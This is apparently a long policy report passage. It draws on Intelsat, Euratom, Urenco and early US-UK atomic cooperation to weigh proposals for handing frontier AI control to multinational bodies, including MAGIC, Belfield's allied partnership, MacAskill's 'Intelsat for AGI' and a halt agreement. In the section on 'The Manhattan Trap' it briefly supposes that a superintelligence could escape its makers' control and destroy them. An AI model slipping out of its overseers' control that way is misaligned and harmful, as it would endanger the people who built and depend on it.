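The Soviet Union had little to gain by joining Intelsat, because most of its long-distance traffic was domestic and a vote based on international calls would have been small. In 1968 it proposed a rival organisation, Intersputnik, which its members founded in 1971. Its founding agreement emphasises respect for the sovereignty and independence of states, in contrast to Intelsat's weighted votes. Intersputnik remained small, and by 1985 the Soviet Union was using Intelsat's satellites as a non-member customer.

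### What stayed in national hands

In early 1964 the Defense Department and COMSAT discussed a shared system in which the American military would reserve about half the capacity. European officials called this a "political non-starter", and Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not take part. General James O'Connell, President Johnson's adviser on telecommunications, warned that the arrangement would make American talk of a peaceful global network look hypocritical. The armed forces eventually set up their own satellites. The permanent agreement allowed Intelsat to provide specialised services such as navigation, but not for military purposes.

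Rockets stayed under national control too, because a rocket that could launch a satellite could also carry a nuclear warhead. The interim agreement excluded launcher inventions from the technology that members shared. In 1965 a US presidential directive barred communications satellites outside Intelsat from American launch sites.

This launch monopoly let the United States protect Intelsat after the treaty had weakened its formal control. The permanent agreement allowed groups of countries to build regional systems, but they had to consult Intelsat first. The Assembly would then judge whether the new system would harm Intelsat economically. Its verdict was only a recommendation, and members who ignored it faced no penalty, but they might have no way to launch their satellites. In *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, from January 1971, U. Alexis Johnson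 told COMSAT's president that the United States would promise to launch a European regional satellite only if two-thirds of the Assembly approved it. He saw "only the remotest possibility" of such a majority if the United States was opposed. Europe's own rocket, Ariane, first flew in 1979, the year COMSAT's management ended.

### Does the case apply to a decisive technology?

Hadshar and MacAskill argue that Intelsat shows a leading country can benefit from sharing an important technology with its allies, and they propose it as a model for an international AGI project. Intelsat is good evidence for the narrower claim that a leading country can quickly reach an interim agreement with a few allies, keep control during the first decisions, and then honour a promise to negotiate terms less favourable to itself. The difficulty of making such a promise credible defeated the 1946 plan, but Intelsat's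 weaker parties took the risk and got what they had hoped for.

The United States was not risking its security, however. When it lost its majority in Intelsat, it gave up some influence over prices, contracts and satellite designs but kept its rockets and military satellites. If AI can speed up the research that produces better AI, the country leading in AI may expect its lead to grow. It would then have a reason to postpone a deal, or to sign an interim agreement and wait until it no longer needed its partners. Hadshar and MacAskill concede that a country with a growing lead may be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control.

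They also note that the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need, and Taiwan's TSMC makes the chips. Those suppliers could give allies the kind of bargaining power that ground stations gave them in the 1960s. But a country needed a ground station for as long as it used the system, while a government that already had enough chips could keep running its models after a supplier cut it off.

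Intelsat's separation of the commercial system from the dangerous technology behind it is the hardest feature to reproduce in AI. Its members could own a telephone satellite together without learning how to build a missile, but an AI consortium's commercial model might also be able to find flaws in a rival's military software. Members could use such a model over a network, as the partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing did, while the leading country kept the weights. That would give them access to a shared service, as Intelsat did, but the country with the weights could ignore their votes at any time.

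## Euratom and Urenco, joint bodies beside national nuclear programmes

Intelsat's members could share telephone satellites without sharing rockets. Cooperation on nuclear energy was harder for Western European governments, because the machines that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. In 1957 six of them founded Euratom, which received formal rights over nuclear material but left each country's programme under national control. In 1970 three governments went much further in a narrower field by combining their uranium enrichment work in one company, Urenco. Urenco later built a plant in the United States while keeping control of its designs, so it is a useful precedent for sharing the output of a dangerous technology without sharing the technology itself.

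### What the treaty gave Euratom

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the Euratom treaty in Rome on 25 March 1957. They gave Euratom's daily work to a Commission of independent officials and kept the most important decisions for a Council of their own ministers.

The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) still makes the Community the owner of all special fissile material (plutonium and enriched uranium) that members produce or import for civilian use. But the next article gives whoever lawfully holds the material an "unlimited right of use and consumption", subject to the rules on safety, inspection and supply. A power company could therefore use uranium that Euratom owned without Euratom deciding how the company ran its reactor.

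Euratom's Supply Agency had first claim on the ores and nuclear materials that members produced, and only the Agency could sign contracts to supply them, whether they came from inside or outside the Community. Producers had to offer their output to the Agency before using, moving or storing it. To give all users equal access, the Agency had to fill every order it legally and physically could, without favouring one lawful use over another. But the treaty allowed producers of enriched uranium to keep what they needed themselves, and users to buy directly abroad if the Agency was too slow or much too expensive.

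Inspection was the strongest of Euratom's powers. The Commission's inspectors could go wherever civilian nuclear material was, see the records and question the staff. If someone refused, the president of the European Court of Justice had three days to decide whether to compel them. The Commission's heaviest penalties for a company were outside management for up to four months and the removal of its nuclear material.

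The treaty gave Euratom much less power over research. It set up a joint research centre, but the ministers had to agree unanimously on its programmes. The Commission could ask for national research plans and advise against duplication, but it could not order anyone to change them.

### Why national programmes kept control

According to *Euratom* (2012), by CVCE, a Luxembourg research centre on European integration, France was a little ahead of its partners in nuclear research and its army wanted a bomb. The historian Deschamps writes in *Euratom and France's military plans* that the leaders of the French atomic energy agency at first feared having to share their advances. They warmed to Euratom when they saw that the other five countries might help pay for civilian reactors and an enrichment plant, which would free French money for weapons.

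West Germany objected to a military exemption from Euratom inspections. It had agreed in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons, and it expected France to use military secrecy to escape inspections that everyone else had to accept. But Chancellor Konrad Adenauer badly wanted the Common Market, which the six states were negotiating at the same time, and he gave way in January 1957. The Euratom treaty therefore exempts material from inspection once a state is processing it for defence or has placed it in a military establishment. France tested its first nuclear bomb in February 1960.

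Commercial interests divided the members too. French reactors ran on natural uranium and American ones on enriched uranium. Deschamps (1997) explains in *Why the EAEC failed* that France's partners cared little about independence from America and bought American reactors. Under an agreement of November 1958, the United States also sold them enriched uranium, with strict controls and a ban on military use. They got the fuel without the technology to make it and had little reason to pay for a European enrichment plant, and France built its own.

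The Euratom Commission was too weak to resist national governments. Étienne Hirsch, its head from 1959, wanted it to have real power over them, and President de Gaulle was offended when Hirsch approached the United States on his own in 1961. Hirsch did not get a second term. Members also expected to get back what they paid in, which split the research centre between four countries. *Rethinking Nuclear Integration*, a paper on the French and Italian nuclear industries, dates Euratom's crisis to 1965. Euratom later gave up its industrial ambitions and concentrated on research such as nuclear fusion.

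### How the supply monopoly worked

The treaty's drafters had expected uranium to be scarce, but it was plentiful when the Supply Agency opened in June 1960. Under the rules adopted that May, buyers of natural uranium found their own suppliers and settled the terms. If the Agency did not object within eight days, it counted as having signed the contract. For enriched uranium, the Agency negotiated alongside the customer and the American seller.

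France eventually stopped using the Agency. After seven years the Council could confirm the supply rules or replace them, and by the end of 1964 it had done neither. France decided the rules had lapsed, and its atomic energy agency made its own deals, including the purchase of 116 kilograms of plutonium from Italy's state electricity company. The Commission did not learn of the deals until it made enquiries in 1968, and it sued France in 1971.

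The European Court of Justice ruled against France in *Judgment of 14. 12. 1971 — Case 7/71* (1971). It held that the members had transferred real powers to a Community of unlimited duration and could take them back only if the treaty expressly allowed it. It also held that the rules remained binding despite a glut of uranium. The court rejected France's defence that the Agency's role had always been a formality and that the Agency had never rejected a contract, though it agreed that the Agency had not managed to set a market price by balancing supply and demand.

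The ruling is strong legal protection for a handoff, because it stopped a large member from quietly taking back a power it had given up. But the Court could only declare that France had broken the treaty, and had no power to fine a government. The ruling also came almost seven years after the date from which France considered itself free of the rules.

The Agency still exists, and the European Union's *Euratom Supply Agency (ESA)* lists 17 staff. EU law still requires supply contracts to go through it, according to World Nuclear News' *Euratom Supply Agency marks diamond anniversary*, but much of its work is monitoring the market and advising power companies to hold stocks and use several suppliers. Its territory shrank when Britain left Euratom in 2020.

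### Urenco

Natural uranium is less than 1 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations need uranium with up to 5 per cent, and bombs usually need about 90 per cent. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier molecules collect near the wall, leaving more uranium-235 near the centre. Thousands of machines repeat this step. A country that can build centrifuges to make power-station fuel can also build them to make bomb material, so the designs are more sensitive than the fuel.

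By the late 1960s Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had each made progress with centrifuges, while the United States dominated the market for enriched uranium. The three governments signed a treaty at Almelo, in the Netherlands, on 4 March 1970. It entitles each government, or a company it names, to an equal share in the joint enterprises that became Urenco (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process*, 1971).

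A joint committee with one representative from each of the three governments supervises the company, and all three must agree on every decision. The committee decides whether to export equipment or material, license the technology or transfer information outside the three countries. It also approves the sites of major plants and changes in the company's ownership, and it can give the company binding orders. Any one government can therefore stop a transfer.

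These vetoes do not depend on owning shares. The British and Dutch states each own a third of Urenco, and two German energy companies own the remaining third. The German government owns no shares but has the same veto as the other two governments.

The treaty also restricted rival national programmes, which had weakened Euratom. The three governments promised to exploit centrifuges commercially only through the partnership. A government with a new commercial research programme had to offer it to the joint company, which had four months to accept. Any partner could leave after ten years with a year's notice, but its duties on secrecy and peaceful use would continue.

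The partners could keep their military work separate. Britain already had nuclear weapons, and the promise about centrifuges covered only commercial use. But the rules barred the company from making weapons-grade uranium, and barred all three partners from using the partnership to help any country without nuclear weapons, including West Germany and the Netherlands, to get them.

Urenco built plants at Capenhurst in England, Almelo in the Netherlands and Gronau in Germany, spreading them among countries as the American consultants had proposed in 1946. But sharing the designs made them less secure, because more people in more places had access to them. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs in the Netherlands for Pakistan.

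### The American plant and the "black box"

In July 1992, Urenco's three governments signed an agreement with the United States that set the terms for an enrichment plant there. The Congressional Research Service (2014) identifies the agreement as the legal basis for Urenco's plant near Eunice, New Mexico. The text, published in the German law gazette as *Gesetz zu der Vereinbarung vom 24. Juli 1992* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 1994), allows centrifuge technology into the United States only to establish, build and operate that plant. The centrifuges and the uranium they enrich may be used only for peaceful purposes.

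People in the industry call this kind of arrangement a "black box". The supplier makes the centrifuges, installs them as sealed units and keeps the drawings and manufacturing methods. The plant's operators feed in gas and draw off the enriched product. Urenco later moved its centrifuge know-how into a separate firm, Enrichment Technology Company, and the French company Areva bought half of it. Both owners received licences to use the technology in their own plants (Carnegie Endowment, 2013).

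A further agreement, signed in Paris in 2011, covered any later American plants that Urenco or Areva might build, though Areva never built the one it had planned. The text, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations using Gas Centrifuge Technology* (2012), does not use the phrase "black box", and it assumes that some classified information will go to the United States, because American regulators have to license a plant.

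Under the agreement, that information goes first to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and only people with a security clearance and specific approval may see it. The American government may not use it for any other purpose unless all four European governments consent in writing. It can go back to the countries it came from but not to anyone else. Most of these limits last as long as the technology stays in the United States, even if the agreement ends.

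American law also classifies data about enrichment, so the performance records of European machines could become American secrets. Before such data goes to Europe, an American citizen must check that it contains nothing the Europeans don't already know, and the regulator audits a sample afterwards.

The United States makes tritium, a gas used in its nuclear warheads, in a civilian power reactor, and its policy is to fuel tritium production with uranium free of foreign peaceful-use conditions. The limit on use therefore prevents it from relying on the enrichment plant in New Mexico for this fuel, even though the plant is on US soil.

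The physical barriers are weaker than the legal ones. American soldiers could quickly occupy the plant and engineers could take the machines apart, but copying them would still require learning to manufacture thousands to very fine tolerances. The United States had also spent decades on its own centrifuges, so it had much less reason to steal the designs than a country with no enrichment programme.

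An AI developer can share output in a similar way by letting partners use a model over a network, or by running it on sealed hardware in a partner's country. But the developer lacks two of Urenco's protections. A buyer can learn almost nothing about building a centrifuge from enriched uranium, while a developer can train a new model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. Stolen weights are also useful without a factory, unlike stolen centrifuge designs. AI suppliers do have the advantage that they can cut off a network service remotely, while a centrifuge already delivered can keep running.

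### Which parts of control moved

The six parts of control can loosely describe both bodies. Fissile material is the nearest equivalent of weights, because it is the finished product that gives its holder a capability, but unlike weights it can't be copied.

| Part of control | Nuclear counterpart | Euratom | Urenco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Legal title to civilian material moved; the holders kept it and used it | The company enriches uranium for customers under peaceful-use conditions |
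| Compute | Reactors and enrichment plants | Stayed with states and companies | Commercial centrifuge plants moved to the joint company |
| Technical know-how | Reactor and centrifuge designs | Mostly stayed; members shared some civilian research | The three partners pooled it and closed it to outsiders |
| Staff | Scientists and operators | Stayed, apart from inspectors and the joint research centre | The company employs its own |
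| Authority | Decisions on use, export and research | Inspection of civilian sites moved; each member could veto joint research programmes | Moved to a committee in which each government has a veto |
| Ownership and income | Shares and profits | Members' companies kept their shares and profits | Equal thirds |

Urenco is the more complete handoff, although it covers only uranium enrichment. Euratom covered a whole industry but received mostly legal rights, while its members kept the plants, the expertise and the money. An AI body that legally owned every model would have the same weakness as Euratom if companies and governments kept the data centres and the researchers.

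Neither Euratom nor Urenco took a lead away from a dominant state. France was ahead of the other Euratom members in its weapons programme, and it refused to submit that programme to inspection. Urenco's partners were at similar stages, and each gained more by pooling its designs than it gave up. The United States, which was far ahead in enrichment, belonged to neither body and went on selling fuel to both groups of countries.

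Both cases are therefore better evidence of how lagging countries can work together than of how a leading country can be persuaded to share. The closest AI equivalent would be a joint project among countries such as Britain, France, Germany and Japan. If the United States joined on Urenco's terms, its smallest partner could block the export of a model that Americans built. The United States avoided that position in Intelsat's early years.

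## Whether national control makes later international control easier or harder

In 1946 the American government negotiated about atomic energy as the sole owner of its country's atomic industry, and the talks failed. In 1964 it successfully negotiated to share control of communications satellites through a private company. These two cases alone can't show that a government should avoid taking over a technology it hopes to share, because a bomb is much harder to share than a telephone relay.

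### What a single owner could offer

A government that owned its country's frontier developers could negotiate about all of them at once. At present, a foreign government that wanted to limit American training runs would need promises from half a dozen companies or an American law binding them. Barnett and Scher think a US national project is far too dangerous to attempt, but they concede that it might simplify a later halt by leaving fewer developers to coordinate. The project would also have to build much of what a halt requires, such as export controls and strong protection for weights and research secrets. If its leaders decided their strategy was too dangerous, they could redirect the project to designing the technology for enforcing a halt.

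A state can also use the law to bar others from owning key materials and facilities. The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, and compensated the previous owners. Nobody else could own a plant capable of making enough of either for a bomb. American diplomats could therefore offer these plants to a United Nations authority without shareholders' consent. Section 8 also prepared for a handoff by letting any later treaty on atomic energy override conflicting parts of the Act.

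A state can, however, make promises about an industry it doesn't own. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, international inspectors visit privately owned chemical plants. Congress could require a licence for large training runs, and the president could then promise other governments a limit on them. Most of the advantages of a stage of national control come from authority over training and release, which a state can assume without taking over the weights, the staff or the shares.

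### How a national project looks from abroad

Barnett and Scher think a national project would alarm China more than development by companies, which looks like ordinary business. Belfield attributes the alarm partly to fear of a surprise attack, which one leader in charge of a secret national project could order without consulting anyone. In a joint project, that leader would have to persuade the partners. The partners would also need to know when a training run began, how long it would last and how much compute it used, and they could share some of this with a rival to reassure it.

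Fear might also lead to a deal. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that other countries could threaten war, or threaten to cut off chipmaking parts, until the leading government shared its model weights. But that handoff would happen during a crisis, with little time to agree on safeguards.

Rivals may become alarmed well before full nationalization. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that Beijing will come to see American developers as part of a national-security project, and safety standards as a way to exclude China. If so, military contracts and export orders could alarm China without giving the American government the power to make international agreements on the industry's behalf.

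Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between governments to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, defeats its own purpose. Those who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. If so, China and Russia would have reason to attack the project before it finished. The AI could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it, and if they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own government.

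They conclude that the two sides face a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to. In their illustration, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. If a country thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, holding back scores 10*p* on average and racing scores 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so inspection would not have to be perfect.

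The result depends on the scores. A government that expected to control its superintelligence safely might score winning at 12 instead of 2, and racing would then score higher whatever the other side did. Katzke and Futerman's argument holds only if leaders accept that winning would be little better than losing. The officials running a national project may be among the least likely to accept this, since their jobs and budgets depend on the opposite view. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites their paper, adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

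Military ownership would also make inspection harder. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance also see enough to threaten a country's security. The problem is smaller if inspectors can examine one technology without seeing others. Drawing on this argument, Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the largest training clusters separate from the computers that run AI for the armed forces. A defence ministry in charge of both would be tempted to combine them.

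### Foreign shareholders and staff

Nationalization would also end foreign investors' stakes in American developers. Compensation would return their money but not their votes or their claim on later profits. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) proposes that AGI companies sell shares around the world, including to rival states. Bostrom points out that a US national project would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live elsewhere, even if Washington ran it democratically. A credible threat of expropriation would do some of the same damage in advance by giving foreign investors less reason to rely on an American company and more reason to back a competitor at home.

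Shares are a limited substitute for international control, though. Bostrom concedes that the American government could still restrict what the companies sold abroad, and that rivals would probably go on building their own AI. Share ownership is also very unequal. He estimates that it is still spread more equally worldwide than influence over an American monopoly would be, but his calculation treats all Americans as having equal influence over a national project and foreigners as having none.

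Security rules would also remove foreign staff. Belfield notes that many government sites admit only citizens, sometimes only people born in the country, and may reject anyone with close relatives in a hostile state. American employers generally can't discriminate this way unless the government requires it. A project that applied such rules would lose the people best placed to form an international staff later.

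### The broken promises to Britain and Canada

Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the American bomb programme during the war. In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, promised not to use the bomb against other countries, or give them information about it, without each other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the joint work. But the two countries would arrange any exchange of information about large plants case by case, and the American president would set the terms for any commercial benefits after the war.

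At Hyde Park in September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full atomic collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat until both countries decided to end it. The Hyde Park memorandum and the earlier Quebec Agreement were both secret. After Roosevelt died, American officials had no authenticated copy of the memorandum, and the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had to ask the British for one. It arrived with a covering note from Churchill, published as *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. Congress did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013).

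In November 1945 President Truman signed a new promise of "full and effective cooperation" with Britain and Canada. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, describes how the governments were soon arguing about what it meant. Britain was planning reactors to make plutonium and wanted American help. American officials doubted that such reactors should be built in a country so exposed to attack. They also said that the UN Charter would oblige them to register a new agreement, and that nothing should endanger the UN talks on atomic energy. The attempt to reach an agreement that included the Soviet Union had become a reason not to share with allies. Truman told the new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, that he had meant to share only basic science.

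Congress then turned the refusal into law. An earlier bill had failed because critics thought it gave the armed forces too much power, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Brown reports in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that Senator Brien McMahon's alternative put civilians in charge and at first offered the prospect of some scientific exchange with other countries. In April 1946 a Senate committee added severe secrecy rules and gave the armed forces an official role, according to *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on the historian's blog Restricted Data. The House of Representatives then added the death penalty for the worst offences.

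Truman signed the Act on 1 August. It barred any exchange of information with other nations on the industrial use of atomic energy until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards existed. "Restricted data" covered power production as well as weapons, so it included most of what Britain wanted. Anyone who passed on such data to give a foreign country, even an ally, an advantage could go to prison for 20 years. Section 8 applied only to agreements made after the Act, so it did not protect the wartime promises.

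Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. It had one strong bargaining advantage with the United States. The two countries were splitting new uranium ore equally, and Britain was accumulating far more than it needed while the American programme ran short. A new arrangement in January 1948 gave the Americans most of the ore and replaced the Quebec Agreement, ending Britain's right to refuse consent to the use of the bomb. In return, the two countries would exchange information in nine areas, as far as American law permitted. Arneson wrote that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept the Americans from sharing as much as Britain wanted.

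In 1951 the U.S. Congress allowed limited exchanges, but each one needed a recommendation from the National Security Council, the president's written approval and 30 days' notice to a congressional committee. Secrecy had given Britain a reason to build its own bomb, and it tested one in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958 Congress let the two countries resume close cooperation on weapons. The new law allowed the sharing of weapon designs only with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own. Britain regained access because it had built a bomb, while Canada was excluded.

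The Act prevented any president from reversing the original refusal without Congress, and restoring full cooperation with America's closest ally took 12 years. It did not cause that refusal, which came months earlier, and it probably didn't defeat the plan for a UN authority, which faced larger obstacles.

### The order of the steps

With satellites, Congress put international cooperation first. It required COMSAT to work with other countries before the company had launched anything, and no national programme had to close. Some of COMSAT's managers later resented losing control, but the US government had already promised to renegotiate.

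State programmes can also merge, as those of Urenco's partners did, but none of the partners had a long lead to give up. National control seems hardest to end when the country has a long lead and strict secrecy laws, whoever owns the industry.

Foreign partners in an AI project would therefore do best to join before a legislature writes the secrecy rules. Lawmakers could then make exceptions for people and governments already inside the project, whereas Congress wrote the 1946 atomic secrecy rules without knowing what Roosevelt had promised Britain. The partners' rights would have to be in a published treaty or statute, since Britain could not enforce its private understanding with Roosevelt after he died.

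Whether a secrecy law expires without legislative action also matters. The 1946 ban continued until Congress acted, and the U.S. Congress's *42 U.S.C. § 2161* (2017) still forbids exchanges of restricted data until international safeguards exist, apart from listed exceptions. An AI secrecy law that expired every few years would require supporters to win its renewal each time.

Partners have the most influence while the leading country still needs something from them. Belfield imagines that allies left out of an American project could start their own, combining Dutch and East Asian chipmaking with British and Canadian researchers. He doubts this threat would be fully credible, because the East Asian allies depend on American military protection.

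The American government can already exclude allies without a new secrecy law. Its export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026 made no exception for citizens of friendly countries. An ally that put money or staff into an American project would need a written exemption from such orders before joining.

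## Proposals for moving frontier AI to a multinational body in stages

Since 2023, researchers have been drafting texts that allies could bargain over if they want their rights in writing before joining an American project. Four proposals would move some control of frontier AI to a body that several states direct, and two others pursue similar goals without a handoff. No government has adopted any of the six.

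### One laboratory and a ban everywhere else

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single, very secure laboratory, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore, with the sole right to develop advanced AI. Governments would forbid anyone else to train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. By Belfield's figures, this was about a twentieth of what OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of the time, had needed. Cloud companies, which already measure how much computing their customers use, would enforce the limit.

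The United States and a few other countries would first ban large training runs on their own territory, then turn these national bans into a treaty creating the consortium. Researchers at the consortium's laboratory would work in separate compartments and risk prison for disclosing secrets. They would start with models no more capable than existing ones and build more capable models only after proving the earlier ones safe. Every member state would share in the benefits, such as new medicines, but not necessarily in the research.

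The proposal sets aside political feasibility and includes no voting rules, so it is unclear who could order the laboratory to stop, or why the US government would shut down its own companies' projects. Later proposals kept the idea of one dominant project but tried to give the leading country a reason to join it.

### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield proposed starting with a pilot rather than a ban. The United States and allies such as Britain, France, Japan and Taiwan would promise to buy a future generation of AI chips, build a cluster with private companies and train one frontier model on it. If that worked, they would pay for a bigger cluster and model, deciding again every year or two. Belfield expected cost to push governments into this, because a leading cluster might need hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030.

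The partnership would later use preferential access to chips to absorb other projects. Chipmakers would sell it their newest chips first, and perhaps sell them to nobody else for a time. Private developers could join, build on the partnership's models or train smaller models of their own. Rival states would stay outside, and the last phase would consist of agreements with them.

The allies would contribute money, chips, energy and researchers but have no vote. Belfield considers unanimity, one vote per country and votes in proportion to contributions, and thinks all three risk gridlock or the US being outvoted. He expects the US government to consult its partners and then decide. The clusters would be in the United States, guarded by American security agencies. Partners could use the finished model over a network, or receive its weights for licensed organisations in their own countries to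 run, much as power stations receive fuel from a central enrichment plant.

Allies could still object or leave, which Belfield thinks would keep American decisions roughly acceptable to most of them. But an ally that left would give up the cluster it had helped pay for, so its main leverage would be over the next generation of chips. Belfield ranks this partnership first for legitimacy because several democracies would take part, though his design gives them only an advisory role.

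### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill proposes giving the partners votes and includes a draft treaty. A few democracies would form a bloc and then bargain with the United States, as the Europeans did over satellites. Of the nine founders, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan would not be a founder, which MacAskill hopes would make it easier for China to join later.

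The plan doesn't specify when the talks would start. MacAskill wants a good design to be ready in case some event suddenly changes political opinion. A companion proposal in Forethought's series does set a trigger. When AI crossed defined capability thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties.

The new organisation would own the AGI models but hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build them, so researchers could stay with their employers. Half of its compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The founders would also hold off-switches for the data centres and fragments of the encrypted weights. Its training runs would be perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but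 he thinks a large lead would let the project slow down at dangerous moments.

Members would need the organisation's permission for any other training run above 10²⁷ operations, 1,000 times MAGIC's limit. They would also have to accept checks that the new model could do little to automate AI research. Other countries could earn "good standing" by keeping to the limit and not attacking members. In return, they would get cheap access to models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut all other countries off from AI-related trade. Permanent terms would follow within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first.

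### Who could pass what

The United States would own 52 per cent of the organisation, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Countries in good standing would receive 10 per cent, half split equally and half by population. Later members, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies and individuals would get none.

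Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions include choosing the company that builds AGI, limiting what goals the AI may have, deploying a model, publishing its weights and amending the treaty. In MacAskill's main text, these need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). None could pass without the United States, because everyone else combined would have at most 48 per cent of the votes. Whether the others could block a major decision that the United States wanted depends on which shares carry votes.

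| Shares that carry votes | Total | American share of the vote | Extra points the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| All except the 23% for later buyers | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Only the founders' | 67 | 77.6% | None |

If votes were cast for every share, the United States and all eight other founders would have 67 per cent, barely more than the 66.7 per cent needed for a major decision. One founder's refusal could then stop the decision unless countries outside the founding group supported it. But if companies and individuals bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would have 52 of the 77 remaining votes, which is more than two-thirds. It would have the same share at the start, before anyone had bought the 23 per cent. Its only restraint in either case would be the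 founders' rule, which required at least five other founders to agree.

Forethought's draft treaty doesn't make clear whether the 10 per cent for non-members carries votes. It lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, while non-members in good standing get profits and access, with no mention of votes. If their shares don't vote, companies and individuals would need to hold only 12 of the 23 points for the United States to reach two-thirds alone. If the shares do vote, they would add little to any one country's influence, since India would have about 1 per cent and most countries less than a tenth of that.

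The draft treaty also omits the founders' rule. Major decisions under the draft need only two-thirds of the vote, so the United States could amend the treaty alone whenever few shares besides its own carried votes. The omission is probably an oversight in a note that MacAskill describes as work in progress, but the rule is the partners' main protection. Intelsat's interim agreement protected partners better, because the United States always needed some of their votes for important decisions.

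### Stopping before building

MacAskill and Belfield both want a coalition to get far ahead and then use its lead to be careful. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want governments to stop first. The authors, Barnett among them, describe six stages, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation:

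1. The American and Chinese heads of state make a joint declaration on AI. They promise not to be the first to use it in cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals, and both countries begin tracking chips.
2. The two governments exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and warn each other before large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them, while other countries make commitments of their own.
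4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers work out how to build superintelligence safely, and governments prepare for its effects on jobs, security and the distribution of power.
6. The world puts those solutions into practice and builds it.

The agreement would transfer authority over training and research, along with supervision of compute. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Anyone whose chips had more total computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to house them in a monitored facility. Owners would keep their chips and models and could keep running existing AI. The agreement would also restrict research on better training methods, because the computation needed to reach a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. The same trend would weaken MacAskill's limit unless his organisation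 kept lowering it.

A council of the United States and China would decide by consensus, and either country could veto the technical staff's decisions. The head of that staff could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Other countries might join the council later. Governments would respond to a forbidden project anywhere with sanctions, and as a last resort with sabotage or military force.

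*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) examines a joint international project only as one possible condition for ending the halt. A single project would let its members balance development against safety research while the ban continued for everyone else. But it would need perhaps unprecedented coordination between states, and if it succeeded, it could become powerful relative to any one of them.

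The choice between stopping first and building a lead depends on how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to make an AI's goals match what people intend. Scher and colleagues think nobody can predict when training will produce a dangerous system, so a coalition with a long lead could still destroy itself. MacAskill has become more hesitant about his own plan, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to solve alignment. If they do, either plan would be less necessary.

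### Two routes without a handoff

Bostrom calls his open global investment model "basically the status quo". The model needs no treaty or triggering event. Companies would sell their shares worldwide, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for any one country. The host government, probably the American one, would promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreigners to sell. It would keep the power to forbid a release or halt development, so only part of the ownership would move abroad.

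Owning shares would not necessarily bring influence. Bostrom illustrates the model with three classes of share, carrying one, 10 and 1,000 votes. If a company's founders held one share in every thousand, all in the top class, and everyone else held the lowest class, the founders would have just over half the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be widely spread. But the people who now control the companies would have to agree to spread them.

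In one version of the model, several companies compete, much as they do today. In the other, the government helps one company take over the field by restricting its competitors' access to chips and waiving antitrust law. Bostrom does not choose between them. The second version would concentrate development about as much as MacAskill's plan, but would not reserve any votes for governments.

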